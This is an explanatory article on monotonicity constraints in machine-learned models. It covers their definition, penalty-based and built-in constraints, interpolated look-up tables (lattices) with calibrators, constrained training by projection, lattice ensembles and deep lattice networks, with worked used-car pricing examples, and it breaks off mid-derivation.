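# Monotonicity constraints and deep lattice networks as interpretable models

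## What is a monotonicity constraint?

A monotonicity constraint is a rule that a machine-learned model's output may move in only one direction when a chosen input rises. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, give the example of a model that estimates a used car's price from inputs such as its make, age and mileage. If two cars differ only in mileage, the estimate for the one driven further should not be higher. Car buyers know this, but a model that learns only from sales records may still get it wrong.

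Suppose the records contain three cars of the same make and year. The first had covered 60,000 km and sold for €9,000, and the second had covered 80,000 km and sold for €8,000. The third had covered 100,000 km but sold for €8,600, because its owner had just replaced the gearbox, which the records don't mention. A flexible model that follows these points closely will predict that the price rises by €600 between 80,000 and 100,000 km. Archer and Wang, in *The Application of Monotonicity Constraints to the Back Propagation Neural Network*, trace this kind of error to two sources. Recorded inputs contain measurement errors, and no list of inputs describes a person or a company completely, so two cases with identical records can have opposite outcomes. With thousands of similar cars, the effect of an occasional new gearbox averages out, but with three it doesn't, and where there are no cars, the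 data don't constrain the curve at all. Even when the training data are perfectly monotone, standard training doesn't guarantee a monotone network, according to *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022).

How common violations of monotonicity are depends on what is counted. Daniels and Feelders, in *Combining domain knowledge and data for house price modelling*, studied houses in the Dutch city of Den Bosch. They found 2,217 pairs in which one house was at least as good as the other on every listed characteristic, and in 78 of those pairs that house had the lower asking price. When they reduced price to two classes, above and below the median, only 9 pairs were out of order. They then trained 100 classification trees, each on a different random half of the data, and 39 of them violated monotonicity somewhere. The violations were mostly slight, with an average extent of at most 1.7%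 by their measure. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, counted individual responses instead. Kriuk trained a model to predict wildfire severity from weather and location, then slightly changed the weather inputs. Where the prediction moved appreciably, it moved against the textbook direction in about 48% of cases, a violation rate close to chance.

The violations seem to come from fitting noise. In *Monotonicity Hints*, Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996) trained a neural network on credit card applications and found that violations grew as the network overfitted, meaning it kept improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones.

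### The definition

Write $x$ for the list of a model's inputs, $x[d]$ for the $d$-th of them and $f(x)$ for the output. The model is monotone in input $d$ if, for every pair $x$ and $x'$ that differ in no input other than $d$,

$$x'[d] \ge x[d] \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') \ge f(x).$$

This is the increasing version. The car example needs the decreasing version for kilometres. Since $f$ is decreasing in an input exactly when $-f$ is increasing in it, a proof or an algorithm for one direction serves for both. The condition must hold for every pair of inputs, including cars that nobody has ever sold and that are far from any training example, so finding no violations on a test set cannot establish the property by itself.

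The $\ge$ in the formula makes this *weak* monotonicity. Strict monotonicity would require $f(x') > f(x)$ whenever $x'[d] > x[d]$, so every extra kilometre would have to raise the output. Gupta and colleagues relax the strict form to the weak one when they train their models. The weak form forbids the output from falling as kilometres increase but doesn't require it to rise, so a model that ignores kilometres altogether is still monotone in kilometres. As Kriuk stresses, such a model is monotone in both directions at once.

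Few models should be monotone in every input. A car's price, for example, falls with age for decades, until the car becomes a classic. A model is *partially monotone* when it is monotone in a chosen subset of its inputs and unconstrained in the rest. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) splits the inputs into a constrained group and a free group, while Kriuk assigns each input $+1$ for increasing, $-1$ for decreasing, or $0$ for free. In a model of car prices, kilometres might get $-1$, safety rating $+1$, and age and colour $0$.

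Constraints on several inputs can together rank cars that differ in more than one input. If car A has fewer kilometres and a better safety rating than car B, and the same age and colour, then A's estimate is at least as high as B's, because changing B's kilometres and then its safety rating to match A's cannot lower the estimate at either step. But if A has fewer kilometres and a *worse* safety rating, one change may raise the estimate while the other lowers it, so the constraints don't determine which car gets the higher estimate. Mathematicians call an ordering that can leave some pairs unranked a partial order.

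### Response, correlation and cause

The constraint concerns how the model's output responds to one input while all the others stay fixed. It is easy to slide from there to a statement about correlation (the input and the outcome rise together in the data) or about cause (raising the input would raise the outcome in the world). These can all have different signs. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, imagine a teacher who estimates from students' grades how many hours they studied. Add a second input, the difficulty of the course, and four invented students:

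| Course | Grade | Hours studied |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70 | 2 |
| Easy | 80 | 4 |
| Hard | 50 | 6 |
| Hard | 60 | 8 |

Within either course, ten more marks go with two more hours. A model that fits the table therefore raises its estimate by two hours for every ten marks when the course is held fixed, so it is monotone increasing in the grade. Across all four students, though, grade and hours have a correlation of −0.6, because the students in the hard course worked longest and got the lowest grades. A straight line fitted to all four students falls by 1.2 hours for every ten marks. If the teacher gives a student ten extra marks, the hours the student has already worked don't change. The effect of ten more marks on hours therefore depends on whether we mean the change in the model's estimate within a course, the trend across all students, or the result of changing a student's grade.

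The model's response differs from the causal effect in this example because causation runs from hours to grades. A hidden common cause can also make them differ. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the familiar example of ice cream sales, which rise along with drownings. A model that predicts drownings from sales will respond to sales, though banning ice cream would not prevent any drownings. The paper also proves that the inputs to which a model responds are the direct causes of the outcome if, roughly, the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly, no relevant variable is missing, and none of the inputs is an effect of the outcome. Real data sets seldom include every relevant variable.

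This matters for constraints because experts often state their knowledge causally, while the constraint acts on the model's response. Zhao and Hastie cite a model of pneumonia deaths that learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The records were accurate. An existing policy sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Without that treatment, their risk may well be much higher. A rule that asthma must never lower the predicted risk would make the model fit those records worse, but it would still be the right rule for a model used to decide who needs intensive care.

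### Priors, and how firmly a constraint holds

A *domain prior* is what experts believe, before seeing the training data, about how an outcome depends on its inputs. Daniels and Feelders observe that economic theory often supplies the sign of an effect but rarely its strength or exact form. A monotonicity constraint requires only the sign. In *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012) wrote down such signs for five public data sets without examining the data. For instance, they specified that heavier cars get fewer miles to the gallon and that higher body mass raises the risk of diabetes. They then built the signs into Bayesian networks, which are probability models structured as a graph of influences. This improved accuracy, particularly with training sets of fewer than ten examples.

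Some constraints are only partly based on prior knowledge. Sill and Abu-Mostafa, for example, used bank data without being told what the inputs meant. They assumed that the output was monotonic in each input, but took the direction from the sign of that input's coefficient in a linear model fitted to the training examples, so only the assumption of monotonicity was strictly a prior.

Monotonicity is one kind of *shape constraint*, which is any rule on the form of the learned function. Other examples are diminishing returns and a single peak. One of the two ways to impose a shape constraint is a *soft constraint*, a penalty during training that discourages violations without excluding them. Sill and Abu-Mostafa generated pairs of inputs that differed in one coordinate and penalised the network for each pair it put in the wrong order. The penalty was the square of the difference between the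 two outputs. On new pairs from the credit problem, the average penalty fell from 0.005115 to 0.000020, about 250 times smaller but not zero. Gupta and colleagues object that such a penalty acts only on the generated pairs.

A *hard constraint* holds for every input, either because the model's construction rules out violations or because someone has proved that the finished model satisfies it. A year after the penalty method, Sill's *Monotonic Networks* presented a network of the first kind, monotone "by virtue of functional form". Ruling out violations entirely, rather than making them rare, matters most where a single violation can do damage. Daniels and Feelders mention a lender that rejects an applicant with a high income but accepts an otherwise identical applicant with a low income.

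### The simplest monotone models

The easiest way to get a hard constraint is to use a linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_d w_d\,x[d]$, which is increasing in input $d$ exactly when the coefficient $w_d$ is not negative. But a linear model of car prices must subtract the same amount for ten thousand extra kilometres on a nearly new sports car as on a fifteen-year-old van. Adding products of inputs lets them interact, but then the signs of the coefficients no longer reliably show whether the function is increasing. With two inputs between 0 and 1, the function $x[1] + x[2] - 0.5\,x[1]x[2]$ is increasing in both, despite its negative coefficient, because its slope in either input never drops below 0.5. Longer polynomials require checking that the slope is non-negative everywhere, which Gupta and colleagues describe as computationally challenging.

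*Isotonic regression*, at the other extreme, assumes no formula. It finds the values closest to the data, in squared error, among all those that respect the required order. For example, suppose four cars that are alike except for distance driven sold for 16, 9, 13 and 14 thousand euros at 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 km. The fitted prices must never rise with distance. The step from 9 to 13 violates this, so the method gives both cars their average price, 11. The step from 11 to 14 is then a violation, so the method gives all three cars the average of their original prices, (9 + 13 + 14) / 3 = 12. The fitted prices are 16, 12, 12 and 12. Such flat stretches are typical, and the weak definition permits them.

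With a single input, the method is fast because computing time grows only in proportion to the number of examples once they are sorted. With several inputs, the examples are only partially ordered, so the simple pooling procedure no longer applies. Gupta and colleagues estimate that the time to solve the general problem grows with the fourth power of the number of examples, so ten times the data can take ten thousand times as long.

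Comparable pairs also become rarer as the number of inputs grows. If ten inputs vary independently, the chance that one of two random examples is at least as high as the other on all ten is 1 in 512. Isotonic regression places no direct restriction on the remaining pairs, and it makes no smoothness assumption that would let one car inform the estimate for a similar one, so it will mostly reproduce the noise. An input with no monotonicity constraint makes comparable pairs even rarer, because two cars are then comparable only if they have exactly the same value for that input.

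Researchers have looked for a middle ground between these extremes since the early 1990s. In *Application of the Back Propagation Neural Network Algorithm with Monotonicity Constraints*, Archer and Wang (1993) brought the idea to neural networks. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) credits them with the oldest and simplest approach, restricting the signs of the network's weights. Sill's penalty and network followed later in the decade. The experiments stayed small for a long time. In Gupta and colleagues' survey of earlier methods, none had more than 12 inputs, and only one, an isotonic regression on two inputs, had more than 3,434 examples. Their own 2016 models handled up to 16 inputs and hundreds of millions of examples. These models used lattices, which are look-up tables of function values with interpolation between the entries. Deep lattice networks,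 which combine many small lattices in layers, came a year later. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), lattice-based methods have since gone into production ranking systems.

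## How is a single lattice made monotone?

The look-up table of a lattice holds the model's outputs at the points of a regular grid. Take a model of used-car prices with two inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The first, $x[1]$, is the safety rating, from no stars (0) to five stars (1). The second, $x[2]$, is the distance driven, reversed so that higher is better: 0 means 200,000 km and 1 means 0 km. With two grid points per input, the grid has four corners, called vertices, and the whole model is a table of four prices in units of €10,000:

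| | 200,000 km ($x[2]=0$) | 0 km ($x[2]=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| No stars ($x[1]=0$) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Five stars ($x[1]=1$) | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Each entry is a *vertex value*, a trainable number that equals the model's output at that vertex. For example, the vertex value for a five-star car with 200,000 km is €4,000. The documentation for the lattice package in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, compares vertex values to the heights of poles set in the ground on a grid, and the model's function to a cloth pulled tight over them.

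### Between the grid points

A three-star car with 100,000 km is at $x = (0.6, 0.5)$, inside the square. Its price is a weighted average of the vertex values,

$$f(x) = \theta^T\phi(x) = \sum_k \theta_k\,\phi_k(x),$$

where $\theta$ is the list of vertex values and $\phi(x)$ is the list of weights, which depend on where $x$ lies. In *multilinear interpolation*, the weight on vertex $v_k$ is

$$\phi_k(x) = \prod_{d=1}^{D} x[d]^{\,v_k[d]}\,(1-x[d])^{\,1-v_k[d]}.$$

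Here $D$ is the number of inputs. Each coordinate $v_k[d]$ of a vertex is 0 or 1, so the exponents only select a factor: $x[d]$ if the vertex is at the upper end of input $d$, and $1-x[d]$ if it is at the lower end. For our car, the weights are 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 on (0,0), 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on (1,0), 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 on (0,1) and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on (1,1). The price is therefore

$$0.2(0.1) + 0.3(0.4) + 0.2(0.5) + 0.3(0.9) = 0.51,$$

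or €5,100. If an input has more than two grid points, the same formula applies within whichever cell of the grid contains $x$.

Multiplying everything out gives $f(x) = 0.1 + 0.3x[1] + 0.4x[2] + 0.1x[1]x[2]$, so this lattice is a polynomial with a product term. The table is an easier way to write it because every entry is a price. The weights are never negative and always sum to 1, so every output lies within the range of the vertex values. Although $f$ isn't linear in $x$, it is linear in $\theta$, so doubling all the vertex values doubles every price. This linearity makes a lattice much easier to train than most nonlinear models.

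### Learning the table from data

Interpolated tables are far older than machine learning. Looking up a few numbers is fast, so old textbooks included tables of sines, and printers use tables to convert colours. Engineers used to fill such a table by fitting some other function to the data, then copying its values at the grid points. In *Lattice Regression* (2009), Garcia and Gupta pointed out that this method ignores the error that interpolation adds. They proposed choosing the vertex values directly to minimise the error of the interpolated outputs on the training data.

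A vertex value is always the model's output at its grid point, but it isn't always the best estimate of the true value there. Suppose the true relationship is $y = x^2$ between 0 and 1, and a one-input table has only two entries. Setting them to the true values, 0 and 1, gives the line $y = x$, which is too high everywhere in between. Setting them to −1/6 and 5/6 lowers the line by 1/6 and cuts the mean squared error from 1/30 to 1/180, even though the output at $x = 0$ is now −1/6 instead of the true value, 0.

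Garcia and Gupta tested lattice regression on an inkjet printer with 918 colours. When they filled the table by Gaussian process regression, which predicts from the similarity between examples, the average colour error was 2.76. Lattice regression reduced the error by a quarter, to 2.07. Using the Gaussian process directly, without a table, gave an error of 2.79.

Some vertices may have no training examples near them, so the data alone don't determine their values. Garcia and Gupta therefore added a penalty on the squared differences between neighbouring vertex values, which makes the function flatter. Gupta and colleagues later added a *torsion* penalty, which discourages twisting instead. In the car table, five stars add 0.3 to the price at 200,000 km and 0.4 at 0 km. The torsion penalty squares the gap between these two differences and adds the square of the matching gap in the other direction,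 which gives $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$. If the last entry were 0.8, the penalty would be zero and the polynomial would have no product term.

### The ordering rule

Neither penalty makes the lattice monotone, but a simple rule on the vertex values does. *A lattice is increasing in input $d$ exactly when, in every pair of neighbouring vertices that differ only in input $d$, the upper vertex has at least as high a value as the lower one.*

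One direction of the proof is immediate. At a vertex, all the weight falls on that vertex, so the model outputs the vertex's value. If a pair is in the wrong order, moving from the lower vertex to the upper one lowers the output, so the model isn't monotone.

For the other direction, Gupta and colleagues group the terms of the weighted average into pairs. The two vertices $k$ and $k'$ of a pair differ only in input $d$, so their weights share every factor except the one for $d$. Write $\alpha_k(x)$ for the product of the shared factors. Then

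$$f(x) = \sum_{(k,k')} \alpha_k(x)\,\big[(1-x[d])\,\theta_k + x[d]\,\theta_{k'}\big],$$

and since $\alpha_k(x)$ doesn't depend on $x[d]$, the slope in that input is

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x[d]} = \sum_{(k,k')} \alpha_k(x)\,(\theta_{k'} - \theta_k).$$

Every $\alpha_k(x)$ is nonnegative, so if every difference $\theta_{k'} - \theta_k$ is also nonnegative, the slope is nonnegative at every $x$. With more than two grid points per input, the same argument applies within each cell. The function has no jumps between cells, so it is monotone across the whole lattice.

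For the safety rating in our example, the two differences are 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. At 100,000 km both shared factors are 0.5, so the slope is 0.5(0.3) + 0.5(0.4) = 0.35, and each extra star adds €700. The shared factors always sum to 1, so the slope is a weighted average of the two differences. It stays between 0.3 and 0.4 for every car, so the table also limits the size of the rating's effect.

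Suppose the bottom-right entry were 0.45 instead of 0.9. The price of a car with no kilometres would then fall from 0.5 to 0.45 as its rating rose from none to five stars. The slope in the rating would be $0.3(1-x[2]) - 0.05x[2]$, which is negative only when $x[2]$ is above about 0.86, or for cars driven less than about 29,000 km. A test on cars with higher mileage would miss this violation, but it can be found by comparing just two entries of the table.

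The rule also shows that the earlier polynomial example, $x[1] + x[2] - 0.5x[1]x[2]$, is monotone. Written as a lattice, it has the vertex values 0, 1, 1 and 1.5, which increase whenever either input goes from 0 to 1.

However, the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of inputs, $D$. With two grid points per input, half of the $2^D$ vertices are at the lower end of any given input, and each has one partner at the upper end. That makes $2^{D-1}$ pairs to compare per input, and $D \cdot 2^{D-1}$ if the model must be monotone in all of them. The car table needs four comparisons. A lattice with 16 inputs needs 524,288, though each compares only two numbers. A partially monotone model needs comparisons only along the inputs in which it must be monotone.

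### A faster way to interpolate

Multilinear interpolation uses every vertex of the cell, which for 20 inputs means over a million weights for a single prediction. *Simplex interpolation* needs only $D+1$ of them. It starts at the vertex where all inputs are 0 and switches the inputs to 1 one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. Our car has $x[1] = 0.6$ and $x[2] = 0.5$, so the path runs from (0,0) to (1,0) to (1,1). The weights are the gaps between successive values: 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, then 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, then 0.5. The price is

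$$0.4(0.1) + 0.1(0.4) + 0.5(0.9) = 0.53,$$

or €5,300. Geometrically, the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1) cuts the square into two triangles, and the function is a flat, tilted surface over each. The €200 difference from the multilinear price comes entirely from how the two methods fill the space between the same four entries.

The ordering rule stays the same. Each triangle, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, contains exactly one pair of vertices that differ only in input $d$, and the slope in $d$ there is the difference between their values. In the safety rating, the slope is 0.3 on our car's side of the diagonal and 0.4 on the other. The two surfaces meet along the diagonal without a jump, so the function never falls as $d$ increases if both slopes are at least zero.

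Gupta and colleagues found that with 20 inputs, simplex interpolation took 750 nanoseconds per prediction and multilinear interpolation took about 12 milliseconds. On the task of deciding whether two business listings describe the same business, switching to simplex interpolation lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 81.6%, which wasn't statistically significant. Simplex interpolation can only bend along the diagonal, so its predictions depend on the direction in which each input is defined. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend defining every constrained input so that the output increases with it, as the car example does with distance.

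### Calibrators

So far, 100,000 km has counted as halfway between 0 and 200,000, but cars lose value faster at first. A finer grid is one remedy, though each extra grid point on one input adds a vertex for every combination of the other inputs' grid points. With 16 inputs and two points each, a third point on distance alone would add 32,768 vertex values.

Gupta and colleagues instead pass each input through a *calibrator*, a one-dimensional function that rescales it before it enters the lattice. For a continuous input, this function is piecewise linear, and its bends, called knots, sit at fixed positions that split the training data into equal shares. Training sets the calibrator's value at each knot, so each added knot gives the model one more parameter. Suppose the calibrator for distance maps 0 km to 1, 50,000 km to 0.45 and 200,000 km to 0. Then 100,000 km, a third of the way from the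 second knot to the third, becomes 0.30 instead of 0.5, and the multilinear price of our car drops to €4,180.

Similarly, a calibrator is monotone if the heights of its knots are in order, and a monotone calibrator followed by a monotone lattice gives a monotone function. Here the calibrator's output falls with distance and the lattice's output rises with the calibrated value, so the price falls with distance.

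A categorical input, such as a country, has no natural position on an axis, so the calibrator learns a position for each category. Gupta and colleagues give an example with pairs of business listings, where the country input has three grid points and the United States is at 0, Germany at 1, Canada at 2 and Argentina at 1.5. The lattice then acts as three small models, one per grid point, and a pair of Argentine listings gets the average of the German and Canadian models. Where experts know the order of the categories, training can enforce it. PyTorch Lattice's *layers*, the documentation of another open-source implementation, describes a calibrator that accepts a list of category pairs that must stay in order. This would suit a car's condition graded poor, fair or good.

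The simpler way to handle missing inputs is to learn one substitute value per input. The alternative is to give "missing" its own slice of vertices, so that the model can treat the other inputs differently when this one is absent. In the business-listing study, which had 8,000 training examples, giving three inputs their own slices reached 81.9% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for substitute values. With 3,000 examples, substitute values did better. With either method, extra inequalities can keep the output for a missing value between the outputs for that input's lowest and highest possible values.

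Calibrators can reduce the number of grid points a lattice needs. Gupta and colleagues tested this on a model that uses five inputs to score how well an advertisement matches a search query. With calibrators, two grid points per input were enough, and the model had 57 parameters: 32 vertex values and five knots for each of the five calibrators. Without calibrators, the best grid had four points per input, or $4^5 = 1{,}024$ vertex values. The smaller model was 78.7% accurate and the larger one 78.4%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They attribute this to the calibrators roughly straightening the relationship between each input and the outcome, which leaves the lattice to model only the interactions, many of which a coarse grid can represent.

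A calibrator bends an input in the same way for every case. With two grid points on distance and multilinear interpolation, the price for any fixed combination of the other inputs is $a + b\,c$, where $c$ is the calibrated distance and only $a$ and $b$ depend on the other inputs. In the example above, 55% of the value that a car loses to distance is lost in the first 50,000 km, whether it is a sports car or a van. If the two depreciate along differently shaped curves, distance needs a third grid point. An unconstrained input with a turning point, such as the age of a car that becomes a classic, also needs a third grid point if its calibrator is monotone. Gupta and colleagues made all their continuous calibrators monotone, but this is optional in PyTorch Lattice.

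### Training under the constraints

With fixed calibrators, training a monotone lattice means solving

$$\min_\theta \;\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i,\ \theta^T\phi(x_i)\big) + R(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad A\theta \le b,$$

where $\ell$ is a loss such as the squared error, $y_i$ is the true outcome for the $i$-th of $n$ training examples and $R$ is a smoothing penalty like those above. Each row of the matrix $A$ contains a single 1 and a single −1, and expresses one comparison. The row for the safety rating at 200,000 km reads $\theta_{(0,0)} - \theta_{(1,0)} \le 0$. Other rows can set limits on the output, for example that no price may be negative.

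This problem is *convex*, because the loss is a convex function of outputs that are linear in $\theta$ and the inequalities define a convex set. Training therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't also a global one.

Training the calibrators at the same time destroys this property, because the output then depends on products of vertex values and calibrator heights. Take a lattice with one input, a vertex value of 0 at the lower end and $\theta$ at the upper end. If the calibrator maps some input to $\alpha$, the output is $\theta\alpha$. If the output should be 0.4, both $\theta = 0.8, \alpha = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0.5, \alpha = 0.8$ fit exactly. In a convex problem, the average of two exact solutions would also be exact, but $\theta = \alpha = 0.65$ gives 0.4225. The result of training can therefore depend on the starting point and the step sizes. Gupta and colleagues started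 from straight-line calibrators and a linear lattice that already satisfied the constraints. They report that this worked well, though accuracy was in some cases quite sensitive to the step sizes.

Each small training step reduces the error on a few examples but may put some vertex values in the wrong order. *Projection* then moves the values to the nearest ones that satisfy the constraints. Suppose a step leaves 0.5 at (1,0) and 0.3 at (1,1), so that a five-star car would be worth less with fewer kilometres. Projection sets both values to 0.4, the nearest pair in the right order. Averaging them this way is the pooling used in isotonic regression, as Morioka, Louidor and Bakst note in *Monotonic Kronecker-Factored Lattice* (2021).

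The repair gets harder when a vertex belongs to several pairs. Suppose the value at (0,1) is 0.45. It must not exceed the value at (1,1) either, but that value is only 0.4 after the first repair. Pooling the two gives 0.425 for both. All the pairs are now in order, but the result isn't the nearest ordered table, which has all three values at about 0.417. Dykstra's algorithm, which TensorFlow's *tfl.lattice_lib.project_by_dykstra* implements, finds the nearest table by cycling through groups of constraints. Before it returns to a group, it undoes the correction it last made for that group. The result is exact only after infinitely many rounds, and stopping earlier leaves small violations. Monotonicity is guaranteed only after a second function, *tfl.lattice_lib.finalize_constraints*, removes these violations with a projection that strictly satisfies every constraint but doesn't find the exact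 nearest point.

In 2016, Gupta and colleagues found it impractical to do a full projection after every step. Their shortcut follows each step until it meets a constraint, then continues only in directions that satisfy that constraint. The vertex values always stay within the permitted region, but they can get stuck in a corner until random variation in later steps moves them out.

Even so, handling the constraints took most of the training time. One of their models decides whether to display an element on a web page. Of its 16 inputs, 15 are constrained, which produces 491,520 inequalities. A single pass through just 20,000 examples took about five minutes, and the whole training took about five hours. They report that training without monotonicity constraints was generally 10 to 1,000 times faster, depending on how far the data departed from monotonicity. Averaging the steps from several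 examples before projecting helped, because the averages broke fewer constraints. Once trained, a monotone lattice is an ordinary table and predicts as fast as an unconstrained one of the same size.

### Why about 20 inputs is the limit

A lattice with two grid points per input has $2^D$ vertex values, so each new input doubles the number of values. Ten inputs need 1,024 values, 20 need about a million and 30 would need over a billion. Gupta and colleagues considered a few million parameters workable on a single machine, so they put the limit at not much more than 20 inputs. Requiring monotonicity in all 20 would also add more than ten million inequalities. Simplex interpolation makes predictions fast at that size but doesn't reduce the number of vertex values.

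Morioka and colleagues shrink the table by making each vertex value a product of one number per input, with a separate number stored for each of that input's grid points. Storage then grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so 20 inputs with two grid points each need 40 numbers. But a single table of this kind can represent only a much narrower set of functions. In a 2 × 2 table of products, the two diagonals must have equal products, so the car values 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 would force the fourth to be 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2.0, or €20,000 instead of €9,000. A single table that increases in two or more inputs also can't contain both negative and positive outputs. Adding several such tables relaxes these limits, and Morioka and colleagues prove that a sum of enough tables can equal any multilinear lattice.

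Another way is to send only a few quantities to the lattice. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (Erdmann, Bentsen and colleagues, 2025) forecasts sunlight for the next 36 hours from the previous four days of data, which is far too many inputs for one lattice. A recurrent neural network first condenses the history. The lattices then combine the result with the one input that must be monotone, the probability level of the forecast. The threshold that sunlight stays below with 90% probability can't be lower than the threshold for 50%, and the ordered vertex values ensure this. Like most lattice models with many inputs, this one also replaces the single large table with many small ones, each taking only some of the inputs.

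## How does a deep lattice network work?

A single lattice with two grid points for each of 54 inputs would have $2^{54}$ vertex values, or about 18 quadrillion. A group of 350 small lattices that each take only six of the inputs has 350 × 64 = 22,400. In *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices*, Milani Fard, Canini and colleagues (2016) used a group of this size, called an *ensemble*, to predict whether a result is a good match for a user. The prediction is a weighted sum,

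$$F(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \alpha_l\, f_l(x[s_l]),$$

where $L$ is the number of lattices, $s_l$ is the subset of inputs that goes into lattice $l$, and $\alpha_l$ is the weight on its output $f_l$.

The ensemble is monotone in an input if every lattice that takes the input is monotone in it and no weight is negative. This condition is stricter than necessary. If one lattice has a slope of −0.1 in the safety rating and another has a slope of 0.3, their sum rises with the rating everywhere. Training still excludes this combination because the constraints apply to each lattice separately.

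An ensemble also leaves out some interactions between inputs. If a car's safety rating and its distance driven are never in the same lattice, an extra star adds the same amount to the price at any distance. Milani Fard and colleagues prove that when all the lattices use the same calibrators, the ensemble equals one large lattice on all the inputs with many of its interactions removed. For models with few inputs, merging the small lattices after training can save memory. One ensemble for 14 inputs had 300 lattices with nine inputs each, for a total of 153,600 vertex values. The merged lattice had 16,384 and made predictions ten times faster.

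### Choosing which inputs share a lattice

The simplest method is to draw the subsets at random, perhaps many times, and keep the ensemble with the lowest error. Milani Fard and colleagues also developed an algorithm called *crystals*, which looks for pairs of inputs that interact. It first trains a two-input lattice for every pair, which means 1,431 lattices for 54 inputs. It then computes each pair's torsion, which measures how much the effect of one input depends on the value of the other. The inputs in a pair with zero torsion don't need to share a lattice, because the ensemble can add their effects.

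The algorithm then looks for subsets that maximise

$$H = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\ \sum_{\{d,e\}\subset s_l} T_{de}\,\gamma^{\,n_{l}(d,e)},$$

where $T_{de}$ is the torsion of inputs $d$ and $e$, and $n_l(d,e)$ is the number of earlier lattices that already contain both. The discount $\gamma$ is usually ½, so a pair counts fully the first time it appears, half the second time and a quarter the third time. Without a discount ($\gamma = 1$), the best choice would be to give every lattice the same high-torsion inputs. With $\gamma = 0$, repeats would count for nothing, which spreads the inputs out more than necessary.

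To find good subsets, crystals first sets how often each input will appear. Every input appears at least once, and those with a higher median torsion appear more often. It then starts from a random arrangement, swaps inputs between lattices whenever a swap raises $H$, and stops when no swap does.

Milani Fard and colleagues tested this on a task with 12 inputs, using lattices with two inputs each. There are 66 possible pairs and about 5.7 billion ways to choose eight of them. Crystals had a substantially lower error than a single random draw. With 32 lattices, it used about a thousandth of the computation required to search through random draws. On the 54-input task, it was 0.25 to 0.30 percentage points more accurate than a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The forest also used about ten times as much memory and took about ten times as long to make predictions.

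Accuracy also depends on how the lattices are trained. On another task, 500 lattices with five inputs each reached 74.8% accuracy when they were trained together and each had its own calibrators. Sharing one set of calibrators lowered accuracy to 74.5%. Training the lattices separately and then fitting the weights lowered it to 72.8%, probably because lattices trained together can specialise.

### The layers

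A calibrated ensemble has one layer of calibrators and one of lattices. A *deep lattice network* (DLN) has more layers, all trained together. *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You et al., 2017) introduced the design. The paper's usual network has six layers: calibrators, a linear embedding, more calibrators, a group of lattices, a third set of calibrators and a final weighted sum.

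The first calibrators rescale the raw inputs to between 0 and 1, as in a single lattice. Seungil You and colleagues space the knots evenly instead of placing them to split the data into equal shares. Deeper in the network, the values that reach a calibrator keep changing during training, so there is no fixed distribution to split.

The *linear embedding* then forms weighted sums of the calibrated inputs. It keeps the monotone inputs $x^m$ apart from the free inputs $x^n$:

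$$z^m = W^m x^m + b^m, \qquad z^n = W^n x^n + b^n, \qquad W^m \ge 0.$$

The entries of $W^m$ must be nonnegative, so no sum in $z^m$ can fall when a monotone input rises. The entries of $W^n$ can have any sign. Training sets these weights, so it also determines which combinations of inputs go into the same lattice. This removes the need for the crystals algorithm, which trains a lattice for every pair of inputs. Seungil You and colleagues found that with more than 50 inputs, this pairwise training could take up a large part of the total training time.

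The next calibrators map the sums back to between 0 and 1, the range that a lattice accepts. A layer of $G$ lattices with $S$ inputs each needs $G \times S$ sums from the embedding, and the network assigns these sums to the lattices at random. The last calibrators rescale the lattice outputs before the final layer, which can also be a lattice, combines them.

After each training step, projection restores the constraints in every layer. In the embedding, it sets any negative weight in $W^m$ to zero. If the starting weights were centred on zero, the first projection would set about half of them to zero. You et al. therefore draw them from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so that only about 2% start negative.

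### Following two inputs through a network

Consider a small network for car prices with one monotone input, the safety rating, and one free input, age. The first calibrators map the rating to $r$, from 0 for no stars to 1 for five, and age to $a$, from 0 for a new car to 1 for a 40-year-old one. To keep the arithmetic short, let the embedding and the later calibrators pass the rating and age to lattice A unchanged. Its vertex values are:

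| Lattice A | New ($a=0$) | 40 years ($a=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| No stars ($r=0$) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Five stars ($r=1$) | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Lattice B receives two rescaled copies of age and no rating. Suppose its output is 0.1 for new and 20-year-old cars and 0.9 for 40-year-old cars, which collectors may want. A final lattice combines the two outputs into a price in units of €10,000:

| Final lattice | B = 0 | B = 1 |
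|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A = 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

For a three-star car that is 20 years old, A is 0.50 and B is 0.1, so the price is €5,500. With a fourth star, A rises to 0.55, B stays the same and the price rises to €5,970. The slope in the rating is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial r} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial A}\cdot\frac{\partial A}{\partial r}.$$

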